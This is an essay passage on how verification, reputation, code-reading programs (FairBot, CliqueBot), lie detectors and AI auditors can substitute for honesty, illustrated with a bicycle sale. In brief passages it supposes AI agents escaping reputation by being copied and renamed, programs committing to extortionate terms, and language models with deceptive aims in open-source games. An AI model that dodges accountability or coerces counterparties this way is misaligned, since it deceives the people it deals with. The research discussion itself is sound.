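The buyer in Lisbon will never deal with the man in Oslo again, so she can't punish him by refusing to trade. But he may want to sell other bicycles. If he expects four more sales, the risk of losing them can deter him from cheating her, provided later buyers are likely enough to hear about it. *q* is then the chance that she notices the fault and reports it truthfully, and that later buyers read and believe her report.

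Suppose buyers notice 80% of faults and report half of those, and later buyers see and believe 60% of the reports. Then *q* is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24, slightly below the 0.25 required, so the seller gains more by cheating even though each step works fairly well.

False accusations make matters worse. Suppose a rival's fake review ruins an honest seller with probability *f* after each sale. He then has less to protect, because he may lose his reputation anyway. Working through the same comparison gives

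*q* ≥ (1 − *d*)/*d* + 2*f*.

If one honest sale in twenty leads to a ruinous false report, the detection rate needed at *d* = 0.8 rises from 25% to 35%. Lies can therefore weaken enforcement by hiding cheating or inventing it.

So verification and enforcement can replace the seller's honesty, but they still depend on someone else's. That honesty is often easier to get, because a buyer who has received her bicycle usually gains nothing by lying about it. It becomes harder to get when sellers can write their own reviews or pay others to write them. A working AI lie detector could raise *q*, but its users would also have to trust its results.

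The seller must also keep the same name. Hardin observes that the person at the other end of an online exchange may "evaporate into the ether at any moment". A swindler who can open a new account after every sale has no future under the old one, so his *d* is effectively zero. AI agents could make this worse, since their owners can easily copy and rename them.

### Programs that read each other's code

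Reputation can't help when a seller has no later sales to lose. Software may offer an alternative, because one program can read another before acting. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) studied a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program can read the other's code and then cooperates or defects. Two programs form a "program equilibrium" if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

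Suppose that the buyer and the seller both submit this program: "If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect."

- The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3.
- If the seller submits anything else, the texts no longer match and the buyer's program defects. The seller then gets 1 if his program defects and 0 if it cooperates.
- The buyer faces the same choice, so neither player gains by switching.

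The players cooperate in a single round without relying on reputation, courts or promises. In an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, saying "I will cooperate if you will" does not bind the player who says it. Tennenholtz notes that programs can give this sentence a precise meaning. The other player can read the condition before acting, and the program will carry it out.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot because it cooperates only with exact copies of itself, and credits earlier versions of the idea to J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee. CliqueBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, but it also rejects many good partners. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that CliqueBot would defect against a copy with an added comment in its code, even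 though the comment doesn't change how the copy acts. If two companies each wrote a CliqueBot for their customers, the programs would defect against each other even though both companies wanted cooperation. A programmer could add a list of acceptable partners, but someone would have to judge every program on the list in advance.

### Cooperation through proof

A better program would look at what its partner does and ignore how its partner's code is written. It could try to simulate the partner, but if the partner does the same, each simulation contains another and neither program ever finishes.

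Barasz and colleagues avoid this with a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as its proof system is sound, meaning it proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot.

The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which looks circular, and mutual defection seems as consistent as mutual cooperation. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, resolves the question. For any statement S, if a suitable formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S.

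Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and B the statement that the second one does. The argument then goes as follows:

1. The second FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of A, so if A is provable, B is true. Likewise, if B is provable, A is true.
2. A proof of "A and B" would contain a proof of each. So if "A and B" is provable, both statements are true.
3. The formal system can establish step 2 for itself, because it follows from the two programs' code.
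4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove "A and B".
5. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate.

This works even if different people wrote the two programs in different programming languages. It also works for programs that search proofs only up to a certain length, if the limit is high enough.

The result depends on what the programs try to prove. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, also consider a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two such programs, given enough time to search, will prove that they both defect and then do so, even though cooperating by default makes them sound friendlier than FairBot. The proof is the argument above with "cooperates" replaced by "defects". Critch and colleagues conclude that outcomes between agents that can read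 each other's code are still poorly understood, even when both programs are short.

Simulation can also work if the programs have a way to stop. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that cooperates without simulating with some small probability and otherwise does what its opponent would do against it. If that probability is 5%, a chain of simulations between two such programs ends after about twenty steps on average. Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer) finds that simulation-based programs are less brittle than CliqueBot, but that without access to shared random numbers they can't achieve every outcome that Tennenholtz's method allows.

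### Openness also permits threats

Players who can use programs to commit to cooperation can also use them to commit to extortion. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce any outcome the players' strategies make possible, as long as each player gets at least their "threat point", the most they can secure when everyone else tries to minimize their payoff. In the bicycle game, each player's threat point is 1, because a player can always defect.

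Suppose the seller submits this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, the buyer always cooperates and the seller defects 60% of the time. Otherwise, defect." If the buyer submits the same program, she gets 3 in 40% of cases and 0 in the rest, an average of 1.2, while the seller averages 4.2. If she submits any other program, she gets at most 1. Once the seller has committed to this program, the buyer does best to accept its terms, and neither of them can gain by switching to another.

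The buyer could have prepared a program of the same kind that favours her. If both players commit themselves before seeing what the other has done, the texts won't match, so both programs will defect and each player will get 1. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, by the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how cooperation between powerful AI systems could fail, warns that credible commitments may let several parties lock in incompatible demands. In games where players can hurt each other more severely than in this one, locked-in threats could leave both sides worse off than if neither had been able to read the other's code.

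Programs can also punish an opponent for reasons unrelated to cheating. Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that it can prove would cooperate with an unconditional defector. It therefore defects against any program that protects itself by refusing to cooperate with such a defector. They don't expect a program like TrollBot to arise naturally, but its existence means that no program can do best against every possible opponent.

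Barasz and colleagues prefer a program called PrudentBot, which cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against any program that cooperates unconditionally, because defecting gives it a payoff of 5 instead of 3. They defend this by arguing that many things we could describe as unconditional cooperators deserve no consideration, such as a cold virus that "chooses" not to mutate into something worse. That is reasonable for viruses, but PrudentBot would also defect against a person who cooperates unconditionally out of kindness and trust. Dafoe and colleagues note more generally that some abilities that help agents cooperate are closely related to those that help them coerce.

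### From short programs to AI agents

Researchers who hoped that AI systems would read each other's code often had much simpler systems in mind than the large neural networks that today's agents run on. According to *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, also from the Center on Long-Term Risk, early discussions often assumed that advanced AI would rest on elegant principles of intelligence, which similar systems might read easily. One agent can confirm that two copies of a neural network are identical, much as CliqueBot does, but nobody knows how to prove that such a network will cooperate in an open-ended negotiation.

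Barasz and colleagues ask whether their theorems imply that sufficiently intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and answer "no, not yet". They think the most artificial part of the set-up is the perfectly reliable exchange of source code, followed by the enormous computations that might be needed to find the proofs. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, likewise presents the FairBot theorem as a proof of concept.

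An AI agent could avoid part of this difficulty by writing a short program to act for it. The other side would then need to read only the program, not the network that wrote it. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) tested language models in such games. The best models scored above 85% on questions about how the programs would behave. When populations of models with cooperative, deceptive or purely payoff-seeking aims played against one another over time, they settled near program equilibria. This makes delegation more plausible, but as the extortion example shows, an equilibrium need not be fair or cooperative.

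The man in Oslo could use such a program to commit his agent to releasing a payment or a digital file, but not to commit himself to packing the right bicycle. The other side also needs to know that the program it read is the one that will run. A seller's assurance of this is another claim that someone has to check, perhaps the marketplace that runs both programs.

In *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, Mark Burgess (2026) starts from the opposite assumption, that no agent can observe what goes on inside another. He developed "promise theory" for software agents that manage data centres. In his account, guarantees are impossible, and an agent that relies on a promise is responsible for planning for a breach, for example by using several suppliers. If two independent suppliers each fail one time in ten, both will fail only one time in a hundred. But suppliers whose agents run on the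 same AI model may all fail together, and spare suppliers are little use to someone buying a single bicycle with money she can't afford to lose.

### What a check depends on

Suppose the seller leaves the bicycle in a locker that opens only when the payment arrives. The buyer's agent could examine the lock and its software. But even if the lock works perfectly, the buyer still has to trust that the locker contains the bicycle as advertised and not a wreck, that the seller has no second key, and that the bicycle isn't stolen.

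Some writers on verifiable commitments call the mechanism that performs a check its kernel, and the surrounding facts that give the result meaning its context. Here the lock and its software are the kernel. Engineers can often test a kernel thoroughly. People know the context from experience, common sense and their knowledge of institutions, and can seldom be as sure of it. Two failures in cryptocurrency show how a check can break down in its kernel or its context.

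The DAO was a venture fund that investors set up in 2016 on Ethereum, a shared ledger that can hold money and run programs. A program held the investors' money so that they would not need to trust a fund manager. But the program paid out withdrawals before it had finished updating its records. Attackers wrote code that repeatedly requested another withdrawal in the middle of the first, while the records still showed money in their account. They drained about $50 million. Trying to prove mathematically that the program never paid out more than an account contained might have revealed the fault.

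What happened next is also evidence against the idea that code can replace institutions. Ethereum's users and developers adopted a new version of the ledger that gave the investors their money back. This showed that the program's rules held only as long as enough people chose not to override them.

Terra failed although its code ran as written. Its digital currency, UST, was meant to be worth one dollar but had no dollar reserves behind it. Anyone could exchange one UST for a dollar's worth of a second currency, LUNA, which the system created on demand. If UST fell to 98 cents, traders could buy it, exchange it for a dollar's worth of LUNA, sell the LUNA and keep two cents. Their buying would push the price of UST back up.

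This worked only while people were willing to buy LUNA. When LUNA traded at $50, exchanging one UST created a fiftieth of a unit of LUNA. At a price of one cent, it would create a hundred units. In 2022 holders lost confidence and rushed to exchange their UST. The new LUNA drove its price down, so each further exchange created even more. Within a week, about $45 billion of market value had disappeared. The program followed its rules, but proving this would not have helped, because the rules could not guarantee willing buyers.

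Even proof-checking software can be wrong. The researcher Tristan Stérin used an AI model to search for bugs in Rocq, a widely used proof checker, and found seven ways to make it accept a proof of a false statement. Rocq's developers fixed them. A FairBot whose checker had such a bug might "prove" that a cheat would cooperate. Using several independently written checkers reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

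### Where the trust goes

Verification seems to shift trust to someone else more often than it removes the need for trust. A buyer who no longer has to trust the seller instead trusts the inspector, the marketplace, or the people who wrote and checked the program, as well as whoever decided what to check. This can still be a great improvement, because a marketplace may have a million sellers but only a few inspectors, who are easier to watch and have more to lose.

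Suppose an inspector expects 99 more jobs, earns 3 for each honest one, and could earn only 1 elsewhere if caught taking a bribe. Under the detection condition, a bribe worth 2 doesn't pay if the chance of exposure is at least 1%. For a seller with only four more sales ahead, the chance has to be at least 25% to deter cheating that gains the same amount. But inspectors can attract larger bribes, because one false certificate may help to sell thousands of bicycles. If the bribe is worth 40, the inspector's chance of exposure has to be about 20%.

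When a trusted inspector fails, everyone who relied on the certificate suffers at the same time. Someone also has to expose the dishonest inspector, by inspecting the bicycles again or by reporting faults that turned up later. Any further inspectors would also have to be checked or trusted, so at some point people either look for themselves or take somebody's word. Verification and enforcement can greatly reduce the number of people who have to be honest, but apparently not to zero.

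The other difficulty is deciding what to check. *A Protocol for Trustless Verification Under Uncertainty* (2025) draws on the economic theory of incomplete contracts, which holds that contracts have to stay open-ended when the parties can't observe or control everything that matters. A contract for a bicycle can require working brakes and a certain frame size, but nobody can list every fault the bicycle might have. Writing down what an AI agent must do to represent its owner's interests well is harder still. People who want to write verifiable promises to AI systems face the same problem. Hardin made a related observation in 2004, writing that the internet is good for things people can readily check but often can't secure commitments to act.

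Verification works best for deals with clear terms and visible results, such as payments and refunds. If a seller knows about a hairline crack that no contract listed and no inspector thought to look for, verification can't make the seller mention it, so the buyer has to rely on the seller's honesty.

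## The proposals for using AI to make people more honest

A buyer could rely on a seller's word more safely if something made the seller less willing to lie. Courts have long used oaths and perjury laws for this purpose. Several writers think AI could discourage lying more effectively, by exposing lies or making them pointless.

### Zones of obligatory candour

In an essay for the online magazine Edge, the writer Sam Harris suggests that deception may harm human cooperation even more than violence does, because wrongs from adultery to genocide depend on lies. He expects scientists to learn how to detect whether someone is lying long before they can read thoughts. Once detectors are cheap and unobtrusive, he imagines them hidden behind the panelling of every courtroom and boardroom. People would move in and out of "zones of obligatory candor", such as press conferences and job interviews,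 and would mind being unable to lie there as little as they now mind being unable to undress in restaurants.

Existing lie detectors fall far short of this. Harris doesn't think the machines would have to run constantly. He argues that most of the gain in honesty would come from people being sure that a detector would be available whenever the stakes were high.

A short calculation shows when he is right. Suppose a job applicant gains *G* by lying, and anyone who sets off the detector loses *L*. The company tests a share *r* of applicants. The detector flags a share *β* of lies and, by mistake, a share *α* of honest statements. A liar can expect *G* − *rβL* and an honest applicant −*rαL*, so lying doesn't pay if

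*r*(*β* − *α*)*L* ≥ *G*.

If the detector flags 90% of lies and 10% of honest statements, and the company tests everyone, a penalty of 1.25 times the gain from lying is enough to deter it. If the company tests one applicant in twenty, the penalty has to be 25 times the gain. Occasional testing can therefore deter lies, but only with heavy penalties, which also fall on honest people whom the detector flags by mistake. *Cheap talk and Lie detection* (Sadakane and Tam, 2022) studies a listener who has to pay for each inspection. In the best arrangement for the listener, speakers with the best news tell the truth, those with the worst news still lie by imitating them, and the listener inspects their claims at random.

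Applicants act on what they believe about *β* and *α*, so even a sham detector can deter them. *The lie deflator* reports that, in an experiment where people could cheat for money, they cheated less after taking a mock polygraph test, whether the experimenters had told them they passed or failed. But people may stop believing in the detector once they get away with lies and tell their friends.

False alarms are a bigger problem when most people are honest, so an alarm becomes weaker evidence of lying as the detector deters more people from lying. If 50 of 1,000 applicants lie, the detector above flags 45 liars and 95 honest people. If the threat of detection then cuts the number of liars to 10, it flags 9 liars and 99 honest people.

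Harris replies that society will come to accept some rate of error, because it already accepts errors by judges and juries, who are poor at recognising lies. This is a reasonable answer for criminal trials, where someone has to reach a verdict anyway. It is less convincing for job interviews, where the detector would lead to accusations that nobody would otherwise have made.

### Keeping score of public statements

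Public figures who make false claims often face few consequences, because most people have forgotten the claims by the time the facts come out. An automated record of how their claims turned out could change this. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes a tool for checking government agencies in *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* (2026). It would compare what agencies say about their spending and results with published statistics, budgets and the agencies' own earlier statements. Journalists or campaigners could run it without any agency's cooperation, because it would need only public data.

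Predictions are easier to score because some scoring rules give a speaker the best expected score for reporting their real belief. Suppose a minister thinks a bridge has a 70% chance of opening on time. Under the Brier score, her penalty is the square of the gap between her stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the bridge opens on time and 0 if it doesn't. If she says 70%, her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. It rises to 0.25 if she says 50% and to 0.30 if she says 100%.

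The scoring rule makes the minister honest only if she cares more about her score than about the votes she might win by feigning confidence. She can also avoid being scored by saying only that the bridge will open "soon". A low score doesn't prove dishonesty, because an honest minister with bad advisers would get one too.

### Rewarding honesty without an answer key

A track record is no use for statements that nobody can check later. If a company asks its employees whether they have ever seen a colleague falsify a record, it has nothing to compare their answers with. In 2004 the behavioural economist Drazen Prelec proposed a scoring method for such questions, the Bayesian truth serum. Each person answers the question and also predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer earns

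ln(share of people who gave it / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. An answer therefore scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. A separate score rewards accurate predictions.

The method works because people treat their own experience as evidence about everyone else's. Suppose employees know that half of all companies are corrupt, and that 50% of staff in corrupt companies have seen a falsified record, compared with 10% in clean ones. An employee who has seen one puts the chance that her company is corrupt at 83%, and predicts that 43% of her colleagues will say they have too. An employee who hasn't seen one puts the chance at 36% and predicts 24%.

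If the company is corrupt and everyone is honest, 50% say yes, but the average prediction is only 32.4%. "Yes" then earns ln(0.5/0.324), or about 0.43, and "no" earns −0.27. If the company is clean, "yes" earns −0.95 and "no" earns 0.20. The employees don't know which kind of company they work for, so they have to weigh the two cases by their own estimates:

| | Expected score for "yes" | Expected score for "no" |
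|---|---|---|
| Employee who has seen a falsified record | 0.20 | −0.19 |
| Employee who has not | −0.45 | 0.03 |

Both employees do best by telling the truth, but only if the others are honest too. If everyone agreed to swap "yes" and "no", they would score just as well. The method also needs many respondents who start from similar assumptions, and a reward large enough to outweigh their reasons for lying, such as the fear of being sacked for saying yes. Anyone who runs a survey could use it, with or without AI.

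### AI intermediaries

People sometimes conceal the truth because proving it would give away too much. A bicycle maker might be happy to prove that its suppliers treat workers well but refuse to name them, in case a competitor approaches them. Forethought proposes an AI auditor for such cases, which would work roughly as follows:

1. The bicycle maker and a retailer jointly hire the auditor and agree on the questions it will answer.
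2. The auditor reads all of the maker's records and asks for anything that seems to be missing.
3. It gives both companies its conclusions and says how confident it is that it saw everything and that nobody tried to mislead it.
4. Its operator deletes the maker's data.

The retailer learns only whether the maker has met the condition. The maker can no longer use confidentiality as an excuse for an unsupported claim. A trusted third party could run the auditor. In more ambitious versions, both companies could check that the hardware runs the agreed program and can't leak or keep the data. A Forethought podcast discusses using the same approach for arms inspections, so that countries could show they were keeping an agreement without revealing military secrets.

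Forethought thinks the auditor would be technically difficult to build, because the most useful versions would have to be extremely reliable. A dishonest company could also feed it forged records, so one of the starting projects Forethought suggests is a system that tries to tell whether its environment is real or fake.

Forethought also proposes AI oversight of public institutions. Its example is the British Post Office, where a faulty computer system called Horizon led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions. An AI system working for an oversight body could compare an institution's public claims with its internal records and pass serious mismatches to human reviewers, without showing them the rest of the data. Existing oversight bodies could start with records they are already allowed to see, but getting a continuous flow of data would probably require new laws. Forethought suggests testing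 these tools on public documents from old cases, such as the emails of the collapsed energy company Enron. The philosopher Onora O'Neill doubts that greater openness makes people more honest.

An intermediary could also help people negotiate. Suppose the seller in Oslo would accept as little as €200 for his bicycle and the buyer would pay up to €230. Each privately tells an AI mediator their limit, and the mediator sets the price halfway between, at €215. The seller has a reason to lie, because the price would rise to €225 if he said his minimum was €220. But he would lose the sale if the buyer's limit were below €220.

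The marketplace could instead fix the price at €210 in advance, ask each side privately whether they accept it, and report only whether both said yes. Lying can't improve the price, so neither side gains by it. But a seller whose minimum is €212 would then lose a sale to a buyer willing to pay €230. Forethought recognises this tradeoff and cites theorems showing that a mediator can't remove every reason to misrepresent one's position without giving up many good deals. It aims for mediators that seldom reward lying. It also suggests that AI arbitrators could add a small penalty for submitting evidence that is very probably fraudulent.

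People also have to be able to believe the go-between, as they could with the truthful one described earlier. Evans and colleagues expect it to reduce fraud and the cost of employing people who put their own interests first. They also think society could hold AI systems to stricter standards than human go-betweens, because it could monitor them more closely and punish their lies more harshly with fewer objections. However, a truthful go-between may simply pass on the seller's false claim that his minimum is €220. It makes the seller more honest only if it can check what he says or set up the deal so that he gains nothing by lying.

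### When liars adapt to the detector

Listeners who know about a lie detector react differently to statements, and speakers then change what they say. Game theorists have reached very different conclusions about whether this makes speakers more honest.

In Min and Ederer (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, a better detector makes speakers lie more. Their own example is a politician who always wants war, but a bicycle dealer works as well. Suppose he has 30 sound bicycles and 60 unsound ones and wants to sell them all. Buyers will buy a bicycle if it has at least an even chance of being sound. The dealer commits himself in advance to a rule for how often he will lie, and buyers know the rule. The detector catches some lies and never flags a true statement. With Min and Ederer's formulas, the dealer does best as follows:

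| Chance of catching a lie | Unsound bicycles he calls sound | Lies the detector catches | Lies that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 25% | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| 50% | 60 | 30 | 30 |

In every row, buyers see 60 bicycles that the dealer calls sound and the detector hasn't flagged, and half of them are sound. The dealer lies as much as he can while keeping buyers willing to buy, so the detector doesn't help buyers until it catches more than half of his lies. Beyond that point he has no more unsound bicycles to lie about, so buyers begin to benefit. He also starts calling some sound bicycles unsound, because if the detector catches that lie, buyers learn that the bicycle is sound.

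This result depends on several assumptions. The dealer loses only the sale if he is caught, and Min and Ederer acknowledge that a dislike of being caught would tend to have the opposite effect. He must also say either "sound" or "unsound". If he could say "it may be either", no detector could flag him, and detection would have no effect. False alarms don't help buyers much either. With a weak detector and a low rate of false alarms, the dealer sells less but buyers are no better off.

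The dealer also has to be able to commit to a policy. A company with a known policy might be able to do this, as might an AI agent whose users can measure how often it lies. Min and Ederer contrast their result with earlier work by Dziuda and Salas, who found that detection reduces lying when speakers can't commit. When commitment is partial, the effect of detection can be erratic. If the dealer's commitment binds only a third of the time, buyers can do better with a weak detector than with a moderately good one.

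The type of error a detector makes can matter as much as its overall quality. In *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018) consider a speaker who gains whenever the listener is wrong. Their example is a company that plants decoys in its computer network and wants attackers to confuse them with real machines. They call a detector "aggressive" if it raises false alarms more often than it misses lies, and "conservative" if it does the reverse.

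If the listener has no strong prior opinion and minds both kinds of mistake equally, the share of truthful messages is *β*/(*α* + *β*) with an aggressive detector and (1 − *β*)/(2 − *α* − *β*) with a conservative one. For example, an aggressive detector that catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 30% of true messages leads to 75% truthful messages, while a conservative one that catches 70% of lies and wrongly flags 10% of true messages leads to 25%.

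Speakers are more truthful with the detector that raises the alarm more readily, because they want to be disbelieved. A true message is quite likely to set off a false alarm, and the listener may then reject it. The listener guesses correctly 75% of the time with either detector, so a detector can make speech more truthful without making the listener better informed. A detector that flagged 20% of true messages and missed 20% of lies would raise the listener's accuracy to 80%.

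An honest seller with a sound bicycle wants the buyer to believe him, and even a dishonest seller may want her to overrate the bicycle only slightly. *Lies and consequences* (Balbuzanov, 2019) studies speakers who want their listeners to overestimate slightly, and finds that they can all tell the whole truth in equilibrium, even if a lie detector catches fewer than half of lies.

In his model, the speaker describes a quality on a scale from 0 to 1 and wants the listener's estimate to exceed the truth by *b*. A liar can't be sure how the listener will react, because that depends on whether the detector catches the lie. If the detector catches lies with probability *p* and the two possible reactions differ by *D*, the speaker best placed to use the lie expects a loss of *p*(1 − *p*)*D*². A speaker who tells the truth loses *b*². Suppose *b* is 0.1 and *D* is 0.5. If the detector catches 40%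 of lies, the expected loss is 0.06 from lying and 0.01 from telling the truth, so the speaker tells the truth. If it catches 97%, the expected loss from lying falls to about 0.007, so the speaker lies. The loss is smaller because the speaker can predict the listener's reaction almost exactly and choose a lie that produces the desired one.

Balbuzanov finds that when speakers must make precise claims, full honesty is possible with a moderately accurate or perfect detector but not with a nearly perfect one. If speakers may be vague, any sufficiently accurate detector can support full honesty. Vague statements help the listener in this model, whereas in Min and Ederer's model they make detection useless. If speakers want to exaggerate by more than a quarter of the scale, no imperfect detector can make all of them honest.

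These results suggest that a detector's effect depends heavily on what happens to the people it catches. A politician who loses nothing when fact-checkers expose him is like the bicycle dealer, so better fact-checking may not make him more honest. The case of a job applicant who would lose the job for lying is closer to the calculation about Harris's zones.

### Penalising lies or penalising deception

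An untrue statement damages the speaker's track record, whether or not it fools anyone. Before awarding damages to investors, a court usually asks whether the false statement caused their loss. *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) examines how these two kinds of penalty affect what people say. It defines "lying" as any departure from what the literal truth requires, and "deception" as giving the listener a false belief.

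The distinction matters because the literal truth can be misleading. Suppose a job applicant's credentials are a poor guide to her ability, perhaps because she was ill during her exams. Let *s* be her ability and *x* the error in her credentials, so that a literally true report is *s* + *x*. If she reports *r* and the employer then estimates her ability at *P*, she gets

*P* − (*c*/2)(*r* − *s* − *x*)² − (*e*/2)(*P* − *s*)².

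She gains from a high estimate, pays a penalty of size *c* for departing from her credentials, and pays a penalty of size *e* for misleading the employer about her ability. The employer knows how applicants behave and corrects for it. If *s* and *x* both have mean 0 and variance 1, Bertomeu and Cheynel's equations give these results:

| Lying penalty *c* | Deception penalty *e* | Average exaggeration | Employer's remaining uncertainty (at most 1) |
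|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.81 | 0.05 |

Without a deception penalty, a heavier lying penalty reduces exaggeration but doesn't help the employer learn more. With a deception penalty, a heavier lying penalty leaves the employer less well informed, because applicants stick more closely to their misleading credentials. The employer learns most in the last row, even though applicants exaggerate most there, because they correct for the errors in their credentials and the employer can subtract the predictable exaggeration.

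Bertomeu and Cheynel conclude that, when lying and deception are penalized separately, punishing deception heavily and tolerating some lying gets almost complete information with the least burden on the speaker. An extra penalty for statements that are both untrue and misleading can reduce that burden further. However, such rules require someone to work out what the listener came to believe, which is much harder than comparing a claim with a record. The argument also assumes that listeners know how much people exaggerate, since a stranger who takes an inflated description literally will be misled.

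Even a penalty that grows with the size of the lie may not make people reveal everything they know. In Kartik (2009), *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, speakers with modest news reveal it exactly, but those with better news all make the same claims, so listeners can't tell them apart.

### Who controls the tools

Whoever runs a detector decides how sensitive it is. Of the two detectors compared above, one would wrongly flag 300 of every 1,000 honest people and the other 100. A government could use the first on its critics and the second on its officials. Whoever keeps a track record can similarly choose which claims to score.

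Evans and colleagues worry that political interests could capture the bodies that judge whether AI statements are true and use them for censorship or propaganda. Even without capture, official judgements could become dogma. To limit these risks, Evans and colleagues propose banning only egregious falsehoods, letting AI systems propose unconventional views, and not tying judges too closely to precedent. They also stress that the standards would apply to AI systems and not restrict human speech, but a tool designed to score or test people can't offer that safeguard.

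Forethought similarly warns that someone could use automated oversight to ruin a department that makes only a normal number of mistakes. It suggests a right of rebuttal that would let the department submit more data before a finding becomes final. This would correct some errors but do little against an operator who wants a particular result. Independent groups could limit an operator's power by running rival trackers on the same public data. Rival audits of confidential records would be harder to arrange because each auditor would need access to the records.

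### Mental privacy

Lie detection also raises the question of whether anyone should be able to compel people to reveal their thoughts. Some legal scholars think reliable detectors would violate the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects people from having to testify against themselves. Harris replies that technology has already weakened this protection, since courts can compel defendants to give blood and saliva. He regards the ban on compelled testimony as a relic of a time when people believed that lying under oath would damn their souls.

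*Schmerber v. California* (1966) weakens the comparison with blood samples. The US Supreme Court allowed compelled blood tests because blood is physical evidence and not testimony, but it warned in the same judgment that compelled lie-detector tests might count as testimony even though they measure bodily responses. Harris's zones would be less intrusive if people could still decline to answer, because the detector would test only what they chose to say. But in a job interview, an applicant could be rejected for staying silent, so this freedom might not offer much protection.

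With an AI auditor, the retailer intrudes less because it sees only a conclusion. But the auditor still reads everything, including employees' messages about matters unrelated to the agreed question. The employees therefore have to trust whoever runs it, even though they didn't hire the auditor.

### Help for colluders

A tool that helps honest people trust one another can also help criminals. Companies that agree to fix prices face a Prisoner's Dilemma, since each could win customers by secretly cutting its price. Suppose their payoffs are those used earlier and they have an 80% chance of dealing with each other again after each round. The cartel can last only if members detect at least a quarter of secret price cuts, so it collapses if they normally notice only one in ten. An AI auditor that confidentially checked their sales records and caught nine in ten could sustain it.

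Forethought accepts that confidential tools could help price-fixers, crime rings and coup plotters. It also worries that people may become more selfish if automated checks replace the social ties that now encourage cooperation. But it argues that the benefits could be very large, and that society could use the same tools to organise against abuses. It also expects someone to build the tools anyway, so it thinks careful developers can do more good by getting involved early.

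The last reply is a reason to influence how people build the tools, but doesn't show that building them sooner is better. Forethought itself treats whether the benefits outweigh the harms as an open question, and favours versions with little potential for misuse, such as open facilitation of group decisions. An auditor could refuse to enforce illegal agreements, but someone would need some access to the confidential terms to make sure that it did. Forethought describes a similar conflict for tools that match people with shared interests, where open data makes surveillance easier and complete secrecy protects colluders.

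## The objection that open institutions do not make people honest

Many of the tools for exposing lies rest on the old belief that people behave better when others can see what they do. Louis Brandeis, later a US Supreme Court justice, popularised the saying that sunlight is the best disinfectant. Governments have since applied the idea to budgets, school results and committee minutes. Institutional transparency means making an organisation's records, reasons or decisions visible to outsiders. Several philosophers and social scientists doubt that it makes the people inside more honest, and some think it can make them less honest.

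### Secrecy and deception

O’Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, a set of excerpts from her Reith Lectures for the BBC, argues that campaigners for openness attack secrecy when the real threat to trust is deception. She reasons in these steps:

1. Nobody can guarantee that other people will keep their word, because someone also has to trust whoever checks on them.
2. Deception destroys trust because deceivers intend to mislead. A passer-by who gives wrong directions in good faith does much less damage.
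3. Secrecy need not destroy trust. Relatives trust each other without disclosing all their finances, and patients tell doctors more because the doctor will keep it confidential.
4. Openness removes secrecy but may leave deception untouched. It can even add to it, because people who know that everything they write will become public "may massage the truth".

One of her examples is the reference letter. Suppose a head teacher writes references for twenty pupils, two of whom cheated in their exams. She can report the cheating if only employers will read the letters, but if the pupils and their parents will read them too, she may leave it out and praise all twenty for something uncontroversial, such as punctuality. Employers then learn less, even though more people can read the letters. American law gives students a right to see the recommendation letters in their university files but lets them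 waive it, and many do because they expect readers to take a confidential letter more seriously.

O'Neill also thinks that large amounts of published information are of little use to people who can't sort it. In her view, people trust well when they can trace a claim to a particular person, question that person and see how the answers hold up. She therefore opposes indiscriminate publication but still wants professionals to be checked, through "intelligent accountability", in which they explain their work to independent people with the time and experience to judge it.

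Her historical evidence is weaker than her account of how openness can backfire. She observes that trust seems to have fallen while transparency increased. But earlier in the lectures she argues that polls show only what people say about trust, while their conduct suggests they still rely on the water companies and hospitals they claim to distrust. If so, it isn't clear that trust fell at all. Even if it did, scandals could have caused both the distrust and the demands for openness.

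### Experts and their overseers

Nguyen (2022), in *Transparency is Surveillance*, thinks that O'Neill underestimated the problem. He is mainly concerned with cases in which the public, or officials acting for it, assess the work of experts. His argument has four steps:

1. This kind of transparency requires experts to justify their actions to people who are not experts.
2. Many of the real reasons for what experts do are not available to such people.
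3. Experts therefore come under pressure to offer reasons that outsiders can understand.
4. The pressure distorts what experts say and do.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. A paediatrician may see at a glance that a baby is seriously ill without being able to list the signs she responded to. A climate scientist can state every reason for preferring one computer model to another, but a listener would need years of training to assess those reasons.

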